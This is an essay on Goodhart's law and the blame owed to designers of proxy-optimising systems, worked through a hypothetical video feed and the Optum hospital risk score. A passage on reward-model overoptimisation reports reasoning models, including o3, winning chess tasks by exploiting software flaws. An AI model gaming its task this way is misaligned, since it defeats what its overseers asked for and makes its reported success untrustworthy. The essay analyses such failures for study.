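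The most important reply to Alexander came from a reader, Ersatz. He understood the slogan to mean that a system's side effects have been considered and the system as a whole judged worthwhile, so the side effects are as much a part of its purpose as the benefits.

Alexander answered that this would make the word "purpose" useless. He imagined a New York government department whose only job is to emit carbon dioxide through a network of pipes, and people sometimes ride motorcycles along the pipes. The department and the bus system both move people and emit carbon dioxide, and "purpose" is the natural word for the difference between them.

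Alexander seems to be right about the word "purpose", but Ersatz's point about acceptance doesn't depend on it. A transport authority that knows its buses emit exhaust and runs them anyway has decided to accept the exhaust, and people can ask whether that was a good decision. Bentham called such effects "obliquely intentional", a term that reflects this decision without implying that exhaust is as much an aim as transport.

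Only people can take side effects into account, though Ersatz wrote that "the system" did. Before the analyst separated the compulsive hours from the enjoyable ones, perhaps nobody had weighed the side effects. In that case, the compulsive viewing was a regular effect of the feed that nobody had accepted as a trade-off.

Another reader, Rob, saw the slogan as a consultant's answer to clients who defended a failing system by restating what it was for. He thought that clients who knew the outcomes and kept the system had tacitly accepted those outcomes as its real purpose. He cited a joke about a man whose outdoor cats keep getting eaten by coyotes. Each time, the man gets another cat from the shelter, until a neighbour remarks that he is just feeding shelter cats to coyotes.

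Alexander granted that this would be a fair answer to someone who used good intentions as a reason never to change anything, but he doubted that many people do. They are more likely to say that the system needs more money, or that the proposed replacement would be worse. Either claim might be true of the feed. If a designer keeps the old ranking running while she spends a month testing a new one, that doesn't mean she has accepted the lost sleep. If she went two years without running a test, it would be hard to believe that she hadn't accepted it.

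Leah Libresco Sargeant suggested a test based on the doctrine of double effect: if the system could do the good without the bad, would it happily switch? She thought a cancer hospital would and the American law requiring environmental reviews of federal projects would not. Alexander found the test interesting but asked who "it" was. If a charity could help the poor just as well without paying its chief executive, the board and donors might be delighted, but the chief executive would not.

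The same difficulty applies to the company that runs the feed, since its engineers and advertising staff may want different things. The test is also too easy for the company to pass, because it would lose nothing by swapping compulsive hours for enjoyable ones. A more revealing test is how much watch time the company would give up to get rid of the compulsive hours.

### Hard problems and bad incentives

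Reddy, one of Alexander's commenters, turned his objection into an essay, *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, which distinguishes people's goals from systems' purposes. An institution's founders, leaders and staff often want different things, so nobody can infer its purpose from a single goal behind it. A bird's wings are plainly for flying, even though nobody had a goal in mind for them.

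Reddy accepts that the slogan fails for the hospital and the army, whose results are poor because their tasks are hard, but he thinks it works where an organisation's own structure and incentives produce the results. A civil service may sincerely want rapid change, but if it rewards caution, he would not call rapid change its purpose. Alexander replied that "goal" and "purpose" mean the same thing, and that we can say the civil service aims at change but has incentives that prevent it.

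That part of the disagreement is mostly about words, but the company can test whether the harm comes from a hard problem or a bad incentive. It could train a second ranking on whether users report the next morning that they were glad they watched. If people who get this version sleep normally, optimising for watch time was keeping the others awake. If they stay up just as late, it may be because any entertaining feed is hard to stop watching in bed. A better proxy would not solve that, and the company would still have to decide whether to offer the feed at night.

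A year before Alexander attacked the slogan, Dash made a much stronger defence of it in *Systems* (2024). He recommends assuming that "the machine is never broken" and that whatever a system produces is what it was designed to produce. He writes that the system is working correctly when American jails hold innocent people in dangerous conditions because they can't afford bail. He thinks intent never matters nearly as much as impact.

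This may be good advice for campaigners, who could otherwise spend years waiting for an institution to correct itself. It is less useful for deciding what went wrong, because Dash's rule describes a bug and a harm caused by the system's objective in the same way. Suppose a time-zone error makes the feed send its morning notifications at 3 a.m. Users lose sleep, the engineers hear about it, and they fix it that afternoon without anyone arguing for the old version. If users instead lose sleep because of the ranking itself, fixing the problem would reduce the number the company is trying to raise.

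### Algorithmic intent

In 2020, the essayist Zack Davis based an argument about intent on the difference between a mistake and a motivated pattern. Someone who adds 143 and 28 and gets 161 has forgotten to carry the one. The error doesn't benefit him, and he'll correct it once someone points it out. Davis contrasts this with a father who wants to talk calmly to his teenage son but loses his temper and makes threats. If he tends to do this just when calm talk isn't getting him what he wants, the outbursts are not random, even if he sincerely regrets them.

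Davis proposed the term *algorithmic intent* for the goal that best explains such a pattern, whether or not the agent is aware of having it. He reasoned that intent, whatever else it may be, is what causes optimised behaviour. If something regularly picks actions that lead to a certain kind of result, it is reasonable to infer an intent behind them. A result that comes back after a disturbance is good evidence of intent. For example, a woman sorting her bookshelf will sort it again if somebody scrambles the books during her break.

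One of Davis's examples comes close to proxy harm. A company has a language model write advertisements and keeps whichever version sells the most. The best-selling version advertises a product as a disinfectant for wolf bites, but the product causes cancer. Davis hopes a court would reject the defence that no human consciously intended to deceive.

The feed's engineers could run a version of the bookshelf test by removing the thousand videos that people watch most after midnight and retraining the ranking. If late viewing returns within a few weeks through other videos, the feed is behaving as though it were steering towards late viewing.

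Anyone using Davis's method should vary the conditions before concluding that a video feed intends lost sleep. Suppose that in one country people who sleep well watch more the next day, enough to make up for the hours they missed at night. Training on total watch time could then favour videos that let people go to bed. The feed steers towards watch time in every case, and it keeps people awake only where that raises watch time. Applied carefully, Davis's method therefore does not support the claim that the feed intends lost sleep as such.

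Inferring a goal that explains the feed's behaviour does not show what the designer intended. Blaming her also requires evidence of what she knew or should have found out. In the wolf-bite case, people at the company chose a filter that rewarded sales regardless of truth. That choice can be reckless or negligent even if nobody meant to deceive.

Readers raised several objections to the wider use of "intent". One asked whether, on this definition, a man with pale skin might "intend" to get more vitamin D from the sun. Another replied with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, predicting something's behaviour by treating it as if it had goals. On that reply, algorithmic intent applies only where attributing a goal gives a much shorter and better description than a physical or mechanical account would, so it does not apply to skin colour.

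A more serious complaint was that people will hear "intent" in its ordinary sense, which usually implies blame. Davis had accepted that his usage might encourage accusations that are hard to disprove, but he wrote that he was not allowed to care about this, only about which words gave the shortest description of what he observed. Several readers told him that he was free to care, and one pointed out that definitions have uses besides giving short descriptions. This objection is strong in a dispute about responsibility, because a juror who hears that a feed "intended" to keep children awake will probably think worse of the people who built it.

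One commenter suggested that intent matters in law and everyday morality mainly because it helps predict future risk, and that a more direct prediction could replace it. If that is right, a feed that restores late viewing after every correction deserves at least as much attention from a regulator as a person who means harm. This would be a reason to control the feed, but not a reason to condemn its designer.

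### Three meanings of "designed harm"

Someone who calls the lost sleep "designed" may mean that the designer aimed at it, that she accepted it for the sake of another goal, or that the design reliably produces it. Different evidence is relevant to each claim.

| Claim about the lost sleep | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The designer aimed at it | A plan that depends on keeping people up, such as a sales target for viewing after midnight | She adopts every remedy that leaves total viewing unchanged |
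| The designer accepted it as a price | Trial results she read before launch; a remedy she rejected because of its cost in watch time; long inaction once she had the figures | Nobody had the figures, or she started work on a remedy when they arrived |
| The design reliably produces it | A controlled comparison with a different ranking; late viewing that returns after retraining | The problem disappears with a bug fix, or is just as bad under any ranking |

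Aiming at the harm is the plainest ground for blame, but the feed's designer could truthfully deny it in most versions of her story.

Accepting a harmful side effect is sometimes blameless. A transport authority may be right to accept exhaust if people need the buses and it can't afford cleaner ones. A hospital accepts that chemotherapy will make its patients ill, but the patients agree to the treatment and stand to gain from it. The feed's users lose sleep while the company collects the advertising revenue, and most of the users have never seen the figures. Whether the designer deserves blame depends on how good her reasons were, what a remedy would have cost, and whether the people harmed had any say in it.

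A designer is not to blame merely because her design reliably produces harm, but she has a duty to act once she knows about it. The harm's regularity can also show that she should have known earlier, because a careful designer would have found a harm that occurs every night in every country. Beer wanted to make this kind of ignorance culpable.

In *Scott*, a forum discussion of Alexander's essay, one participant argued that because every system has effects nobody can foresee, its designers must build in a way to detect and respond to them. If they don't, he concluded, tolerating those effects is part of the system's purpose. That goes too far, since a designer can forget to install a monitor without deciding to tolerate anything, though forgetting may still be negligent. Another participant worried that people might set up a system precisely so that harm would happen without their having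 to intend it. A designer who tells her analysts not to look at the night-time figures comes very close to doing this.

Alexander suspected that the slogan appeals to people partly because its vagueness lets them suggest things they would otherwise have to argue for. "Designed" can be misused in the same way, as can "addictive design", a phrase that regulators and courts now use. A critic may prove by experiment that the ranking makes people lose sleep and leave the audience to conclude that somebody wanted it to. A company can exploit the same ambiguity by replying that it never set out to keep anyone awake. That may be true, but it leaves open whether the company knew its users would lose sleep and decided to let that happen.

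## What Goodhart's law lets a designer predict

Whether the company should have known that its users would lose sleep depends partly on how much anyone can predict about a proxy before optimising it. Goodhart's law is only a general warning. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four mechanisms, some of which a designer can foresee much more easily than others.

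### Four ways a proxy fails

| Form | What goes wrong | An AI example | Can the designer see it before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score contains noise, so choosing the highest scorers also means choosing the luckiest | A company tries a thousand versions of its feed on small groups and launches the one with the longest viewing, which was partly lucky | Yes, by testing the winner again on new users |
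| Extremal | Optimisation pushes the system into a range where the old link between score and goal no longer holds | Up to an hour a day, people who watch more enjoy the feed more; training pushes some of them to six hours | Only if her tests push as hard as training will |
| Causal | Score and goal go together, but raising the score doesn't raise the goal | Informative answers tend to be long, so a chatbot that learns to write long answers pads them | Often, by an experiment that changes the score directly |
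| Adversarial | Others with their own aims learn what the score rewards and exploit it | Video makers hold back the ending to keep people watching | Hardly ever in tests, though past cases make it easy to expect |

Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the regressional form is unavoidable, because any inexact measure diverges from its goal among the highest scores. It is also the easiest form to correct. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height. Tall players are better on average, but the chosen team will be less skilled than it would be if the general trend held in full. A statistician who knows how strongly height and skill are correlated can estimate the likely shortfall in advance.

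The extremal form is more dangerous because it can appear with little or no warning. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. On calm days, its readings would match the true wind speed, however many were taken. Similarly, designers may learn nothing from a trial that adds ten minutes to people's viewing about what a ranking will do when it eventually adds three hours.

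Causal failures can happen even to someone who understands the original relationship. A planner may have an accurate map of wind speeds and still build so many windmills that they slow the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant note that such failures may come from a mistaken view of cause and effect or a "simple lack of foresight". YouTube's 2012 reasoning that people watched more when they were happier with what they found has this weakness. Even if happiness leads to more viewing, lengthening the viewing by other means may not make anyone happier. The company could test this by switching autoplay on for a random half of its users and asking both halves how they felt about their evening.

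Testing helps least with the adversarial form, because most of the people who will exploit a score appear only after release. Designers can learn more from past cases. Thomas and Uminsky think people will almost inevitably game a metric that is given too much power. When the English health service set a target for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals made patients wait outside in queues of ambulances. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had been.

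Demski and Garrabrant think the four forms of Goodhart's law tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation grows stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A designer who has corrected for noise may therefore have dealt with only the mildest form.

### A video that scores 4

Suppose each video's score is its true value to users plus an error. Value and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One video scores 4, and the designer wants to estimate its true value.

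Value and error vary equally, so on average they contribute equally to a high score. The best estimate is 2 points of value and 2 of error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which for averages of zero is:

expected value = score × variance of value ÷ (variance of value + variance of error)

In this example, the video's expected value is 4 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 2, half its score. It is still a better choice than a video that scores 2, which has an expected value of 1. If this sort of noise were the only problem, optimising harder would always help, though by less than the increase in score.

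Now suppose that videos score above their true value because they are hard to stop watching, and that each point of error causes 1.5 points of harm through lost sleep, which the score doesn't count. The video that scores 4 has an expected 2 points of error, so it does 3 points of harm, and its expected net value is 2 − 3 = −1. A video that scores 8 has an expected net value of −2, so the designer makes the feed worse every time she raises the average score.

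A more accurate measure would solve her problem. If she halved the standard deviation of the error, its variance would fall to 0.25, and a score of 4 would consist of 3.2 points of value and 0.8 of error. The harm would be 1.2 points and the net value would be 2.

She could work out the first answer, 2 points of value, by comparing scores with a survey of what users thought of the videos. She could not reach −1 that way, because finding the figure of 1.5 requires measuring sleep. With these numbers, net value falls as scores rise across the whole range, not only at the top, so a study of a few hundred videos with accurate figures for harm would probably reveal the pattern before launch.

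### When errors are rare and huge

Very large errors almost never occur under a normal distribution, but under a *heavy-tailed* distribution they are just common enough, though still rare, to change what happens when someone searches hard for the highest score.

As a simplified example, suppose 999 in every 1,000 videos have no error, and the remaining one has an error between 0 and 1,000. True values vary as before. If the designer picks the top scorer out of 100 videos, usually none of them is faulty, and her choice has an average true value of about 2.3. If she picks the top scorer out of 100,000, about a hundred are faulty, and the winner is nearly always the one with the biggest error, whatever its true value. The average true value of her choice drops almost to 0, which is what she would get by picking at random. If each point of error also brought 1.5 points of harm, the winner would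 do nearly 1,500 points of harm.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, modelled a score as the goal plus an error. They proved that Goodhart's law is very weak when the errors are normally distributed, but that score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers when the errors have a power-law tail heavier than the goal's.

These results assumed that the error doesn't depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption and defined four outcomes, according to what happens as the designer accepts only higher and higher scores:

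- *No Goodhart*: the score stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum.
- *Benign*: the score gradually stops distinguishing among the top items, but the goal still rises to its maximum.
- *Weak*: the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- *Strong*: the goal falls to its minimum.

They found the benign outcome when goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. The video example fails this condition once harm is counted, because the gap between score and net value (the error) then has nearly twice the variance of net value (the goal).

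Majka and El-Mhamdi also constructed a case with the strong outcome, in which the error is heavy-tailed and the largest errors tend to go with the least valuable items. A feed would resemble it if the videos that people find hardest to turn off were also the ones they value least. Oddly, a lighter tail makes the loss larger here. Doubling the required score eventually cuts the expected value to a quarter with one setting of the tail, and to a sixteenth with a lighter one. So a designer needs to know which videos the errors affect, as well as how large the errors are, to judge her risk.

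In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) doubt that developers of general-purpose AI can know how a proxy's errors are distributed. Nobody can write down everything people want from such a system, so nobody can measure the distribution or locate in advance the point at which further optimisation does harm. They regard this harm as a plausible default and call for a limit on optimisation. Their conclusion is more cautious than the mathematics requires. The proofs cover only particular distributions, as they acknowledge, and not knowing the tail of the error distribution doesn't show that it is heavy enough to do harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi ask for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications.

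### What a proxy leaves out

In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled a world with several valuable attributes and limited resources, so that at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The proxy in their model counts only some of these attributes. They proved that if optimisation continues until the proxy reaches its maximum, every attribute it omits ends up at its lowest possible level.

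Neth reproduces the proof. Suppose the proxy is at its maximum but some omitted attribute is still above its minimum. Someone could then reduce that attribute slightly without affecting the proxy, and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy counts. The proxy would rise, so it can't have been at its maximum.

Neth points out that the same reasoning applies to proxies that only correlate with the goal, as watch time does. The feed's score counts the hours a user spends watching but not those he spends asleep or with his friends. Since a day has only 24 hours, a feed with complete control of his day would leave him no time for either.

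Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell went further and argued that overall value must eventually fall. Neth shows that this depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. In his example, people care equally about happiness and beauty, and the best achievable outcome is 3.32 of each. A planner who maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. The total falls from 6 to 4.25 if she started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if she started with 2 of each.

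He therefore adds a condition he calls *Actual Balance*. It requires that some omitted attribute be above its minimum today and matter so much that any world in which it fell to that minimum would be worse than the present one. Where this condition holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. It surely holds for sleep, since no number of good videos would make up for never sleeping. But the result concerns the long run, and the designer cannot use it to predict how soon the decline will start.

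### An experiment with a known truth

Gao and colleagues measured the decline in an experiment on chatbots. Developers often train a chatbot with a *reward model*, a program that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Its score is a proxy for human approval. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used one large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to reproduce its choices, optimised a chatbot against these smaller models, and tracked how the large model scored the chatbot's answers.

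The true score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. In one version of the experiment, the chatbot wrote *n* answers and the researchers kept the one with the highest proxy score. The true score *R* then followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where *d* is the distance between the optimised chatbot's behaviour and the original's, and α and β depend on the reward model. On this formula the true score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance all the gains have gone. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000. They also found that larger reward models and more training data led to less of this overoptimisation, so a designer has some control over how bad the decline will be.

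This is a much more exact prediction than Goodhart's law gives, but the researchers could make it only because they had the true score. Most designers use a proxy because they don't have the true score. The formula also predicts only how much approval the chatbot will lose, not whether its answers will become tedious or dangerous.

Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall to the extremal form. They warned that the pattern might not hold once models could manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not. More recent models have come closer to doing so. In tests cited by Maier and colleagues, researchers told reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, to beat a strong chess engine, and the models often registered wins by exploiting flaws in the software.

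### Three levels of prediction

A designer may foresee only that a proxy will diverge in some way from the intended goal, or also what kind of harm this will cause, or even who will be harmed and when.

Goodhart's law alone lets a designer predict only that the proxy and the goal will diverge if the optimisation is strong enough. It doesn't establish that the divergence will hurt anyone, because in the benign case performance on the goal keeps improving. Maier and colleagues call the loss of control they fear "predictable" and also say that nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand. These claims are compatible, since a designer can be confident that a system will fail without knowing when.

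To predict the kind of harm, the designer needs facts about her product. By Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, whatever competes with the score for the same resource is at risk, so she can start by looking there. For a feed the resource is users' time, which they also need for sleep. A trial that records users' sleep as well as their viewing can confirm that the feed reduces it. Another company's experience can also be evidence. If an earlier feed has kept teenagers up all night, the designer of the next can expect the same harm without relying on the theorem.

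The designer will still miss things she didn't think to measure, and she may learn more about them from a worried parent's letter than from another month of viewing figures. Thomas and Uminsky quote Chris Wiggins, chief data scientist at the New York Times, who argued that because nobody can foresee everything users will experience, nobody can know in advance which metrics would capture it. They recommend using several metrics together, collecting users' own accounts, and involving the people the system will affect most.

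El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard trials before release as "very insufficient" because they don't capture how an algorithm changes its surroundings once it is in use. During a two-week trial of a new video ranking, for example, nobody has yet started making videos to suit it. A designer who relies on a clean trial and never checks again hasn't tested how the system behaves after people adapt to it.

Before release, a designer usually cannot predict who will suffer or when. A trial might show that teenagers who already sleep badly are at high risk, but not that a particular boy will sleep through an exam. The designer can still be responsible for the harm. A brewery that knowingly sells a contaminated batch cannot defend itself by saying it did not know who would drink it. Liability in negligence also depends mainly on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, rather than on whether the particular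 victim could be identified.

Unlike a brewery, a company that runs a personalised feed keeps a record of each customer. After a few months, it may see in its logs that an account registered to a fifteen-year-old is active at 3 a.m. on most school nights. The company could not have identified this user at launch, but it can now, and it could send him a reminder or turn off his autoplay.

### Goodhart's law as an accusation

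Thomas and Uminsky listed failed metrics in schools, hospitals, banks and recommender systems 45 years after Goodhart's law was first stated. A critic might therefore argue that a designer who optimises a proxy today cannot reasonably be surprised when the proxy fails.

Goodhart's law is a good answer to a designer who claims she never imagined that watch time and wellbeing could diverge. If she expected some divergence but looked for it in the wrong place, the answer is poor, because knowing that something will go wrong didn't tell her what. She may have spent months checking whether the feed promoted false or violent videos, and not thought of sleep.

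Every drug company knows that drugs have side effects. That knowledge obliged the makers of a new antibiotic to run trials before selling it, but it doesn't mean they foresaw that the drug would damage people's hearing. Goodhart's law gives the feed's designer the same kind of reason to investigate. She can't excuse a failure to look by saying that she didn't know the details, because she knew enough to investigate. If she looked carefully and missed the problem, the law adds little to the case against her. How thoroughly she should look depends partly on how much time and money that takes.

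How much a designer can predict also depends on when she chooses the proxy. A designer who chose watch time in 2012 could have known Goodhart's law, but she had fewer failed recommender systems to learn from than a designer who chooses it now.

### Goodhart's law as an excuse

The company could also use Goodhart's law in its own defence. It could argue that every proxy diverges from its goal, and that everyone who manages anything complicated uses proxies, so it has only done what schools and hospitals do. If the law is grounds for blaming everybody, it gives no reason to blame this company in particular.

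The excuse seems right for the regressional form, because nobody can build a noiseless measure and so nobody deserves blame for failing to. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that any natural definition of Goodhart's law that includes this form becomes very broad. Accusing a designer of ignoring the law, defined that broadly, would mean almost nothing.

Every proxy has some error, but some can do more harm than others, and the designer decides which proxy to use, what else to measure and how hard to optimise. The designer can therefore still be to blame for the harm, just as a driver who never has her brakes checked is to blame when they fail, even though all brakes wear out.

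Demski and Garrabrant describe *quantilization*, which makes the last of these decisions explicit. Instead of taking the option with the highest score, the system chooses at random from the top fraction of a set of options the designer has reason to trust. If the average error in the whole set is at most *c* and the system chooses from the top fraction *f*, the expected overestimate is at most *c*/*f*. With an average error of 0.02, this limit is 0.2 for the top 10% and 2 for the top 1%, so a designer who moves from 10% to 1% accepts ten times the possible error in return for higher scores. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that designers will always have a set they can trust, and they warn that the system may still fail suddenly. But the designer chooses *f*, and others can ask her to justify that choice.

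Neth answers the excuse more directly in his case against proxy optimisation. He accepts the use of proxies but objects to *maximising* a fixed one, which under Actual Balance eventually makes things worse than they were at the start. He thinks AI makes this more likely, because developers optimise so intensively, and more damaging, because they release systems to so many people. The remedy he finds most plausible is to stop when things get worse and look for a better proxy. On this view, the company did nothing unusual in choosing watch time, but it went wrong if it kept trying to increase it after its users had begun to suffer.

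The designer can reply that she may not know when that moment has come. Neth concedes that this is a serious difficulty, because a proxy's effects can be delayed and other causes can produce the same symptoms. If users sleep badly in June, exams or hot weather might be the reason. But a company can keep a random group of users on the old ranking. Exams and hot weather would affect both groups' sleep, so if users on the new ranking sleep an hour less than the others, the designer can't blame the time of year.

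## A hospital risk score that used cost to stand for need

The feed's designer is hypothetical, so we can stipulate what she knows. We have a partial record of what the real makers of a risk score used in American hospitals learned about its effects, and when.

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. These programmes provide dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems buy software that ranks patients by how much they are likely to need one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these products. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The study did not name the product, but the Wall Street Journal identified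 its maker as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, according to a press round-up by KFF Health News.

### Why cost looked like a good proxy

The software uses a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and bills, to predict what the patient's care will cost the following year. It does not use race as an input. The hospital in the study automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked patients' own doctors to consider it for anyone above the 55th.

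The goal was to find the patients who most needed help, and the score used cost as a proxy for that need. Sicker people use more care on average, and claims data record its cost precisely, whereas health has no single measure. The programmes also exist partly to save money. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used scores in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice.

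Cost can understate need because not everyone who needs care gets it. Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes. One lives near a clinic and sees a specialist every few months. The other has no car and loses pay whenever she takes a morning off, so she goes only when she feels very ill. Her bills are lower, so the software gives her a lower score, and the nurse goes to the first woman.

Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that poorer patients face, such as transport and child care, and to distrust of doctors. Some researchers trace that distrust partly to the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. Doctors' own attitudes may also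 contribute. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the preventive care they were offered.

### What the researchers found

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The researchers had the software's inputs, target and scores, as well as the patients' later medical records, a combination outsiders rarely see.

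At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

However, the software was built to predict cost, and Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. A company that checked its cost predictions by race would have found little wrong. Better predictions would not have helped, because even a perfect forecast of cost would reproduce the gap in spending. The video feed differs in this respect, because its harm grows as training increases viewing time.

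The study's most quoted figure is that a corrected score would raise the Black share of patients put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. The simulation used illnesses recorded during the year being predicted, which would not be available to a score in real use. The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, and compared the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

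| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A realistic correction therefore nearly doubled the share of Black patients, a large effect but well short of the one in the simulation. Doctors had corrected only a little of the problem themselves. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% there would have been if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

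After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own national data for 3,695,943 patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the system's target with one that combined predicted health and predicted cost, without changing anything else. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The researchers kept working with the company without pay and hoped a later version would include the improvements, but this does not show that hospitals ever received one.

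### Before anyone pointed out the flaw

The company apparently set out to predict cost, and its score did so accurately. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the bias as inadvertent, and nothing in their study suggests that anyone wanted Black patients to go without nurses. If responsibility requires intent, then the company is not responsible for the harm.

On a foresight-based account, responsibility also depends on what the company should have known. Health researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs. The software's inputs included diagnoses, so the company had a measure of illness to compare with its scores. Once researchers asked, it confirmed the problem on millions of patients. Any designer who knew about the spending gap and considered how it would affect a cost target could have predicted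 the kind of harm and which group would suffer it.

In the company's favour, its score passed the test the whole industry used. The relevant knowledge may also have been split between health economists, who knew about the spending gap, and engineers, who knew that the target was cost. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests that data scientists may not have realised how much unequal access would affect the scores, compliance staff may not have known how to audit for it, and doctors may not have known that a low score could reflect a lack of treatment.

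Following industry custom is only a partial defence to a charge of negligence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few owners supplied them. The company that made the score was probably careless in the same way, as was much of its industry. This is a fairly mild criticism, but it would be milder if the link between spending and race had been obscure.

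### After the company knew

The study appeared in October 2019, and New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive on 25 October. They called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* quotes their demand that the company show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it. Optum responded that the researchers had confirmed its cost model to be "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", as NBC News reported in *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm*. That was true, but the problem was that predicted cost was being used to stand for need.

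The regulators took an outcome-based view, on which it doesn't matter when the company found out. A woman who missed a place in 2018 lost the same help as one who missed it in 2020. But if the company had left the score unchanged, most people would judge it more harshly for the 2020 case. Its aim, the software and the kind of harm would have been the same in both years. Only its knowledge would have changed, so the harsher judgement can't rest on intent.

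When the company learned of the flaw, it could warn its customers at once. It was not obliged to switch the score off immediately, because hospitals might have fallen back on something worse and a new model needs testing. Hospitals could limit the damage while they waited for a new model. In one of the study's simulations, a hospital kept the cost score but, among patients with similar scores, chose those with the most predicted illness. This raised the share of Black patients in the programme from 18.3% to 26.9%.

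Once the researchers and the company had a correction that used the existing system, the company had even less excuse for delay. The correction did have a drawback, because a model trained on illness is worse at finding expensive patients. In the experiment in the table, the patients it selected accounted for 12.1% of costs, against 16.5% for the model trained on cost. Switching might set back a hospital that mainly wanted to save money, but not one that wanted to help its sickest patients, so a buyer's decision at this point is good evidence of its true goal.

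### Why keeping a proxy is different from choosing it

When the company chose cost, it assumed that spending tracks need closely enough to be fair. The assumption was wrong, but a company could make it in good faith. Anyone who keeps the score after reading the study can no longer rely on that assumption. They know which patients lose places and roughly what it would cost to prevent this, so they need a reason for keeping the score that they could give to those patients. Testing a replacement might be a good enough reason for some months, but it would be much harder to tell a woman with uncontrolled diabetes that they kept the old score because it finds more expensive patients.

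The hospital in the study calculated new scores for every enrolment period and used them to decide who got a nurse, and the manufacturer supplied the score for that use. Leaving the system unchanged was therefore more than an omission by either of them, which matters because people are usually less responsible for what they allow than for what they do.

A better objection is that the replacement has faults too. A count of chronic conditions probably also understates the needs of people who seldom see a doctor, because they have fewer recorded diagnoses. This is a reason to keep improving the target, but hardly one to go back to cost, which seems to have a similar fault on a larger scale. Places are also limited, so a new score takes some from people who would have had them under the old one. A hospital could reasonably let current patients finish their treatment before applying the new ranking.

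The study also made the problem known to other companies. Milliman, a rival vendor, tested two of its own models in 2020 using the study's definition of bias and reported no sign of bias, though the test was not independent and the models used diagnoses. A firm that built a new hospital score on cost after 2019 would deserve more blame than Optum did for its original choice, because a leading journal had by then published the evidence against the proxy.

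### Griggs, Feeney and the meaning of discriminatory intent

American law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which is intentional discrimination, from *disparate impact*, which is the use of a neutral-looking policy that disadvantages a protected group more than others, whatever the intent. This distinction closely fits the case. Hunton's *Disparate Impact in Name Only*, a law firm's guide, explains that the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, and that Congress added it to the statute in 1991.

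In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which also concerned a proxy, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against a North Carolina power company without finding that it had meant to discriminate. The company used high-school diplomas and two general aptitude tests to decide who could have any but its lowest-paid jobs. Black people in the state were far less likely than White people to have diplomas, and White employees hired before the rule were doing the work well without them. The company had never properly checked whether its requirements measured ability to do the job.

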